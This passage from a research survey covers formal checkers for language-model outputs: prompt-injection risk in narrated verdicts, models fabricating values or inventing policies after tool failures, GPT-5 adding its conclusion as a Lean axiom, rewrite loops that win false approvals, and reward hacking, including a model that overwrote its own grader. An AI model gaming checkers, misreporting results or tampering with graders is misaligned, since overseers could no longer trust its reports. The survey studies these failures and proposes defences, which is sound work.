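Better detection requires a monitor that also reads the conclusion. Huang and Deng prove that a perfect monitor of this kind is no easier to build than a program that gives the right answer itself. Let *v* be the certified verdict and ρ(*v*) the correct conclusion for it, so that ρ(unsatisfiable) is "holds" and ρ(satisfiable) is "does not hold". Suppose a monitor accepts a conclusion exactly when it equals ρ(*v*). A program can then find the right answer without the language model by giving the monitor the verdict and the conclusion "holds". The answer is "holds"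 if the monitor accepts and "does not hold" if it rejects.

The same method works for any list of possible answers, though it may be slow for a long one. Conversely, a program that can compute ρ(*v*) can check the model's conclusion by comparing the two. The proof requires the monitor to accept correct conclusions, because a monitor that blocked every reply would catch every wrong answer without identifying any right ones.

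For a yes-or-no question, ρ is a table with two rows. A designer who has that table can skip the monitor and print the conclusion straight from the verdict, which Huang and Deng call enforcement. Planted text then can't change the conclusion, because no language model writes it. Their counts imply the following rates of wrong conclusions under attack:

| Defence | Wrong conclusions that reach the user |
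|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Monitor that reads the restated verdict | 35% |
| Hardened prompt | 14% |
| Hardened prompt and monitor | about 7.5% |
| Conclusion printed from the verdict | 0% |

The zero follows from the design if the verdict and the table are both correct. The table is worth testing, because its rows are easy to swap when "satisfiable" means that something has gone wrong.

### Misreporting without an attacker

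Even when nobody is trying to mislead them, models also depart from results they have been given. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models on tasks where a fixed rule turns intermediate answers into a decision, such as adding up the points on a marking scheme to get a grade. The researchers changed some of the intermediate answers and asked for the decision again. On three of the four tasks, in an average of 18 to 23 percent of cases, the model's first decision followed from the intermediate answers but its decision after the change did not.

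One explanation is that a model can often work out its own answer from the original material and uses that answer instead. DeepSeek-R1's attempts to solve Huang and Deng's formulas itself are consistent with this. Firmer instructions did not help on a fact-checking task, where an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model passed both checks 31 percent of the time with the standard prompt, 31 percent when the prompt gave the edited answers priority, and 21 percent when it did so more forcefully.

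When an outside program computed the decision from the model's intermediate answers, the gap fell below three points in most cases. This is good evidence for taking the calculation away from the model. But Somov and colleagues counted the program's output as the decision, so the result doesn't show whether a model would have reported that output correctly. Small models also made mistakes when passing their answers to the program, and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma still had a gap of 26 points on the grading task.

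A simpler measure is to require a status line in which the model states whether the tool call worked before it answers. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026) gave models unusable tool results, and 14.1 percent of the responses were dishonest. In those responses, the models either asserted a value the tool had not supplied or declined to answer and cited an invented policy or limitation. When the prompt required the status line, the rate fell to 0.9 percent.

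This precaution helps prevent accidental misreporting but offers little assurance against planted text. Huang and Deng's models also had to restate the verdict, and they restated it correctly in more than half of the wrong answers. However, the models wrote the restatement after their explanation, and putting it first might have helped.

### When yes or no is not enough

The airline could print its replies from a table like this:

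| Verdict on *refund* | Fixed message |
|---|---|
| valid | Our rules entitle you to a refund. |
| invalid | Our rules do not allow a refund. |
| satisfiable | We can't decide this yet. Have you flown any part of the journey? |

The last row uses "satisfiable" in Amazon's sense, for a claim that the rules neither prove nor rule out. No program that sees only this verdict can give every passenger the right yes or no. Huang and Deng conclude that an attacker can then choose the conclusion freely. The answer in the table avoids this problem by stating whether the facts so far are enough to decide, which the verdict does settle.

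Each message should also state the claim that the solver checked, since "Your request is approved" could seem to cover more than the formula did. Fixed templates can generate such messages from the formula.

Fixed sentences are blunt, so a company may want a model to add a friendlier explanation, but this brings back part of the risk. Planted text could make the explanation promise a refund just below a line that refuses one, and some passengers would believe the longer text. Huang and Deng's guarantee covers only the conclusion. Their experiment counted only complete reversals, so it would have missed a message with the right conclusion but a missing condition. The safest design shows no text that a model wrote after the verdict.

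Another way to avoid narration is to check the finished message. Amazon's service translates the chatbot's answer and checks the translation, though it doesn't itself protect against prompt injection. If the application sends exactly the answer that the solver found valid, no model can misreport the verdict afterwards. The reliability of the check then depends on whether the translation captured what the answer said.

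The answer to many questions is a number or a name, which a table of verdicts can't supply. *RePro* (2026) describes a system that rewrites mathematical problems and copies the answer character by character from a proof that has passed the checker. A second step confirms that the copied text is what the question asked for. Suppose the question asks for the sum of two unknowns, and the proof establishes that they are 3 and 4 and that their sum is 7. All three numbers come from the proof, but only 7 is the answer. Copying prevents the system from inventing a number, but something still has to choose among the numbers in the proof. If a language model makes that choice, planted text might influence it.

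The system in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) removes the choice of what to display by making the displayed answer part of the statement that the proof checker verifies. In one example, the checker confirms that the answer, 34, equals (17 + 19) − (2 + 0), where the four numbers come from recorded tool calls. The user sees that same 34. This takes more work than a two-row table because someone has to define in advance how the recorded values combine into an answer.

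*Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) proves that a concrete input is enough to check a solver's finding that a program can reach some condition. Anyone can run the original program on that input and see whether the condition occurs, without trusting the solver or the translation. A finding that the condition can never occur can't be checked this way.

The same asymmetry applies to a misreported verdict. If the message falsely reports that the lift can move with its doors open, the engineer can ask for the sequence of events, and there won't be one. If it falsely reports that the lift is safe, the message contains nothing to replay, so the engineer has to get the conclusion from the certified verdict.

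## Does the language model learn to satisfy the checker instead of the task?

Even without an attacker, a pipeline can produce more false approvals if something in it rewards acceptance. For example, a user may ask the model to prove an answer they have already chosen. An application may have the model revise a rejected answer until the checker approves it, or a developer may train the model with the checker's verdict as its reward.

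### Asking for a proof of a chosen answer

Kim and colleagues tested whether models distort a translation to obtain a proof, which they call formalization gaming. Whatever the model's intentions, they count a translation as gaming if it contains an error and a faithful translation would not have led to a proof.

In one study, two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, received 303 logic problems in English. For each problem, the model had to write the premises as axioms in Lean, write the conclusion as a theorem, and try to prove either the theorem or its negation. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a model can prove anything by adding the right one.

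In one version of the test, the models did all this in a single pass, under three conditions. In the free condition, the models chose their own answer, including "uncertain". In the directed condition, the researchers asked once for a proof that the conclusion was true and once for a proof that it was false, and the models could report failure. The nudged condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out an example of a model reporting failure.

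The models mostly did not satisfy the checker at the expense of the task. In the free condition, 94 to 98 percent of their definite answers were correct. When the researchers asked for a particular proof, the models reported failure in 40 to 76 percent of cases. If a model proves a conclusion both true and false, either its translation has changed or the premises contradict each other. On the larger of the two problem sets, this happened with 7 to 11 of the 203 problems, depending on the model and condition. After the researchers removed faulty problems, at most four of these cases remained.

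Kim and colleagues conclude that there was no systematic gaming, but the nudge had some effect. GPT-5's wrong proofs on the larger set rose from 40 in the directed condition to 59 in the nudged one, out of about 1,200 attempts in each. Another language model, acting as judge, attributed 17 of 49 errors in the nudged condition to unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two conditions. These numbers are small, but the judge missed some unfaithful translations, and the researchers tried no pressure stronger than a hint.

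In a two-stage version, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then received them back with the original problem and was told to prove the theorem without changing either. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. The researchers classified 105 of these cases, and in 59 the new axiom was the conclusion itself. In most of the others, it stated common knowledge or an invented fact, or created a contradiction.

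GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed proofs. On 73 problems, it added an axiom in some runs but not others. The runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the rest. A simple program can catch added axioms by comparing the axioms before and after the second stage.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms in the second stage, because its errors came earlier. One problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 recorded the premise as a fact about the place, could not derive the conclusion about the event, and added that conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 recorded the premise as a fact about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. It noted in its written reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial. Its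 axioms did not change between the stages, so comparing them did not reveal the error, and the judge missed it too. An answer key would not have exposed the empty proof either, because DeepSeek-R1's answer, "true", was correct.

Splitting the work into two stages did not make the answers more reliable. On the larger set, the share of definite answers that were correct fell from 94 to 71 percent for GPT-5 and from 94 to 78 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The design may explain part of the drop. In the second stage, the model was asked to prove whatever theorem it had produced in the first, although about a third of these problems have no proof either way, and it could not go back to fix a bad translation. A developer who uses two stages should at least let the model report in the second that no proof exists.

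### Rewriting until the checker approves

An and colleagues tested the rewriting loop that AWS recommends on human-vetted policies from six businesses. The share of valid answers rose from 9 percent to 46 percent after three rounds. Within five rounds, 83 percent of "invalid" answers and 69 percent of "satisfiable" ones became valid, but only 25 percent of those with an ambiguous translation and none of the "impossible" ones did.

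These are ARc's own verdicts, so the rise could mean that more answers became right, that more wrong answers got through, or both. A second experiment gives some evidence about wrong answers. It used the ConditionalQA-logic benchmark, where any approval of an answer to one of the 14 unanswerable questions is a false approval. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrote the answers for up to ten rounds, with a different checker in the loop each time:

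| Checker in the loop | Approved at first | Approved at the end | Unanswerable questions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc | 10.5% | 23.6% | 1 of 14 |
| Three language-model judges | 23.8% | 77.6% | 9 of 14 |
| One language-model judge | 42.0% | 99.8% | 14 of 14 |
| Fact-checking prompt, first version | 38.7% | 100% | 14 of 14 |
| Fact-checking prompt, second version | 53.6% | 99.6% | 14 of 14 |

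With three of the five checkers, the loop found an answer that the checker accepted for every unanswerable question. The single judge was Claude Sonnet 3.7, the same model that wrote the answers, so it may have had the same blind spots in both roles.

ARc did far better, but with only 14 questions, its true error rate could still plausibly be 30 percent. These questions may also have suited ARc, because a policy model often has no variables for things the document doesn't cover. Answers that contradict the policy could be a harder test.

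A loop can concentrate errors even if the model learns nothing from the feedback. Suppose an application handles 1,000 questions. The model always answers 900 of them correctly, and the other 100 have no correct answer. In each round, the checker approves 30 percent of the correct answers and 2 percent of the wrong ones, and the model retries the questions whose answers were rejected.

| Round | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Wrong share of approvals |
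|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 2.0 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 65 | 1.8 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 11 | 1.7 | 13% |

Correct answers leave the loop quickly, so questions without a correct answer make up a growing share of the rest. An approval in the tenth round is therefore much weaker evidence of correctness than one in the first, even though the checker has not changed. This is a good reason to limit the number of rounds and send questions that reach the limit to a person.

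Feedback can add to the effect by showing the model what to change. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of imperfect checkers, describes an audit of a benchmark of real software bugs. An attacker with one attempt per task passed the tests with a known-incorrect patch on 18.4 percent of the sampled tasks, and an attacker that could revise its patch succeeded on 28.5 percent.

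The best way to evaluate a feedback loop is with a judge that took no part in it. *SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) did this for a system that translates mathematics problems into Lean statements. When the system received only the compiler's error messages, its own language-model rater judged 74.7 percent of the final statements faithful, and an outside judge put the figure at 75.0 percent. When the loop also used the rater's criticism, the rater's figure rose to 93.7 percent, but the outside judge's rose only to 77.3 percent. The outside judge was another language model and required four agreeing verdicts, so it may have missed some real improvements. Still, the rater's approval clearly became a less reliable sign of faithfulness once the loop had optimized for it.

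### How training finds false approvals

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to each question, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a wrong answer passes by chance, it earns the same reward as a correct one. The model then produces similar answers more often, and those that pass reinforce the behavior further.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this lowers correctness. Let *p* be the share of all answers that the checker approves, and *q* the share of approved answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*). Over time *t*, this share changes at the rate

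(1 − *q*) · d*p*/d*t* − *p* · d*q*/d*t*

The first term is the gain from more approvals, and the second is the loss as approvals shift towards wrong answers. Correctness falls whenever the second term is larger. For example, if the checker approves 60 percent of answers and half of those are wrong, 30 percent of all answers are correct. If training then raises *p* to 80 percent and *q* to 70 percent, the average reward rises by a third, but the share of correct answers falls to 24 percent.

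The process can reinforce itself because wrong answers influence each update in proportion to their share of the approved answers. As they become more common, training favours them more strongly. But *q* does not always rise, because a change that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones can also make approved errors more or less likely, depending on what the answers have in common.

Moya and colleagues showed that a language model of half a billion parameters can learn to satisfy the checker instead of the task. The model had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each question contained a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the answers to new questions, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The researchers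 made this checker easy to exploit, so the result doesn't indicate how often this happens in practice.

They also prove that a developer cannot detect the problem from the checker's record alone. Imagine two training runs with the same model and checker. In one, every approved answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, which are the same in both cases, so the answers, rewards and updates follow the same pattern. An alarm that uses only this record will therefore go off equally often in both runs, however many verdicts the record contains.

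A developer therefore needs another source of information about correctness, such as people who audit a sample of the approved answers. Moya and colleagues used such audits to adjust each update so that it moved the model away from known errors. In the digit task, correctness reached 97.2 percent when they audited every approved answer and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of them. The audits have to be accurate and include the kinds of errors the model is learning to make.

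### An early example from mathematics

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that a more accurate checker can be a worse training reward. At the time, most developers who trained models on mathematics used handwritten rules to compare the final answer with an answer key. Answers that passed were almost always correct, but the rules rejected about 14 percent of correct answers, often because they were written in a different but equivalent form, such as 90° for 0.5π.

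The researchers added a small language model to recheck rejected answers, which raised the trained model's average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3 percent. They then trained the small model to judge answers better. On a fixed set of answers, its precision (the share of its approvals that were right) rose from 68 to 73 percent, and its recall (the share of right answers it approved) rose from 49 to 62 percent.

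During training with the improved judge, the reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations, while scores from an independent assessment by GPT-4o fell. The model had learned to submit a single symbol or long, meaningless text, which the judge accepted. The best version from this run scored only 55.6 percent.

The original judge also accepted many nonsense answers when the researchers tested it directly, but the model being trained never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model wasn't strong enough to do so. A successful training run is therefore weak evidence that the same checker would withstand a more capable model. A different type of judge, which gives its verdict without first writing its reasoning, stayed very close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout training.

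### Which errors training exploits

A symbolic checker rejects gibberish, but a model can still learn during training to exploit what the checker doesn't test. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which models had to work out a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the answer gave each example the right label. Models learned to list the labels without finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74 percent of the hard tasks. A stricter checker, built to close this shortcut, kept the reward close to true performance.

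Their main conclusion is that the type of error matters more than how often it occurs. Suppose a checker's mistakes are random, with a false-approval rate *a* and a rate *b* of rejecting correct answers. The average reward for a correct answer is then 1 − *b*, the average for a wrong one is *a*, and the difference is

*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

As long as *J* is positive, correct answers receive more reward on average than wrong ones, and training should move in the right direction, but more slowly than with a perfect checker. On its benchmark, ARc approved 14.9 percent of correct answers and 1.8 percent of wrong ones, so *J* would be about 0.13. If ARc's errors were random, its training signal would be roughly an eighth as strong as a perfect checker's.

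Models can tolerate a surprising amount of random error in their rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent without the reversals. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30 percent of the questions.

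An error that the model can learn to trigger is much more dangerous. In another experiment, an arithmetic checker also accepted any answer containing a particular keyword. A model trained with this checker was right 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 85.6 percent for a model trained with an accurate checker. A different trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because it didn't give the model enough of an advantage.

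*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) tested both types of error on a task closer to policy checking. Its policies allow or block an agent's action based on ten facts, such as the tool and the user's authorization level. These facts can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to compute exactly which facts determine each decision. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain the decisions. Its true score was high if it cited the facts that determined each decision and left out the others.

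The researchers then made seven damaged versions of the checker and trained the model against each one, using the exact checker to track the true score. The model started at 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs.

| Checker used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| One policy rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Cannot tell some related facts apart | 0.844 and 0.806 |
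| A language model identifies the cited facts | 0.865 |
| Misreads each fact 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each fact 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Misreads each fact 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Rewards finding the relevant facts, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.692 |
| Rewards citing enough facts to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |

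The model exploited the checkers in the last two rows by citing almost everything. In one explanation, it cited eight facts when three determined the decision. The checker in the last row gave this model an average score of 0.940 on new policies, although the model's true score had fallen below its starting value. The checker that looked only at the decision gave nearly every answer full marks, because nearly every answer stated the right decision, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

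Training against a checker with a missing rule did no measurable harm, even though deleting the most important rule from one policy changed the decision in 10.1 percent of the 124,416 cases. This kind of training depends on how explanations rank against each other, and the missing rule rarely changed the ranking. The model also couldn't choose which cases it explained. An agent that chooses its own actions could learn to seek out the cases that a missing rule leaves unchecked, so this result doesn't justify tolerating missing rules.

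When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and models, the checker that rewards citing enough facts lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, and clearly in seven. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs. The researchers could not explain this difference, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

How widely a checker repeats the same mistake also affects how much the model exploits it. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions with a checker that accepted exactly one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13 percent of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After training, that share was 2.5 percent when the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each question and 16 percent when it accepted the same one for all 64. If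 the checker accepts a particular wrong answer on only one question, training on the other 63 discourages that answer. The 16 percent is an average over ten runs with widely varying results, so it isn't clear that the share rose above its starting level, but in almost all training settings it ended higher when more questions shared the wrong answer. For a policy checker, this suggests fixing a misreading that affects many kinds of message before several that each affect only one.

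An imperfect checker can still be useful for training. Gupta and Joshi report on a system that translated a model's answers into Lean and rewarded those it could prove. Only 84.5 percent of the answers it accepted were correct, but models trained with it did about as well on average as models trained with the right answers. Evidence on defences is limited because only seven of the 58 studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

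### Keeping the statement separate from the proof

The core of a proof checker such as Lean is small and hard to exploit, but a model that can edit the theorem statement, the permitted axioms or the build environment can pass the check without proving the intended theorem. Someone other than the model therefore has to set and lock all three before the proof search begins.

A model that can change the statement can prove something easier. A valid proof may then establish very little, as Hirtz and colleagues show for problems that ask for an answer. Suppose a problem asks for all whole numbers with some property, and the formal statement is "there is a set that contains exactly the numbers with this property". A prover can offer "the set of numbers with this property". The proof is correct, but it doesn't identify any of the numbers.

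Letting the model include the answer in the statement also creates the risk that the answer is a guess. When Hirtz and colleagues had a model translate such problems in one step without a solution, it put a guessed answer into more than 70 percent of the statements. Their system splits translation into several steps and tells the model not to solve the problem, which reduced the figure to 2.7 percent. A person who knows what the problem means should still approve the statement.

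Fixing the statement isn't enough if the model can add axioms, as GPT-5 did in the two-stage experiment. Ordinary mathematics relies on a few standard axioms, so instead of banning them all, the operator can list the permitted ones and have a program reject any proof that depends on others. The program must also reject any proof that uses Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

The build environment includes the version of the checker, its libraries, and the scripts that run it and report the result. Lean can run code while it compiles a file. If code in a file from an untrusted model can alter a definition or the script that reports success, the model can get approval without a valid proof of the intended theorem. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparable case in programming, in which a small model could overwrite the program that graded its work. By the end of training, 99.9 percent of its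 attempts exploited this access, and only 1.2 percent solved the task. In another study, better protection of the graders for tool-using agents reduced the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without lowering task success.

A safer arrangement is to give the model a copy of the statement and accept only a proof in return. The operator compiles the proof in an isolated environment that the model can't change. A program outside that environment then confirms that the compiled theorem matches the approved statement, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the checker's core accepts it. These checks would have rejected the proofs that relied on GPT-5's added axioms. DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation would still have passed unless someone had compared its axioms with the original problem, because the error was already in the material that the second stage treated as fixed.

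In a policy checker, the rules and variable descriptions correspond to the theorem statement. An agent that can edit them, or the tests that protect them, can make a forbidden action pass as compliant even when the solver works correctly. The agent should be able to propose changes, but a person who doesn't benefit when its actions are approved should decide whether to adopt them.
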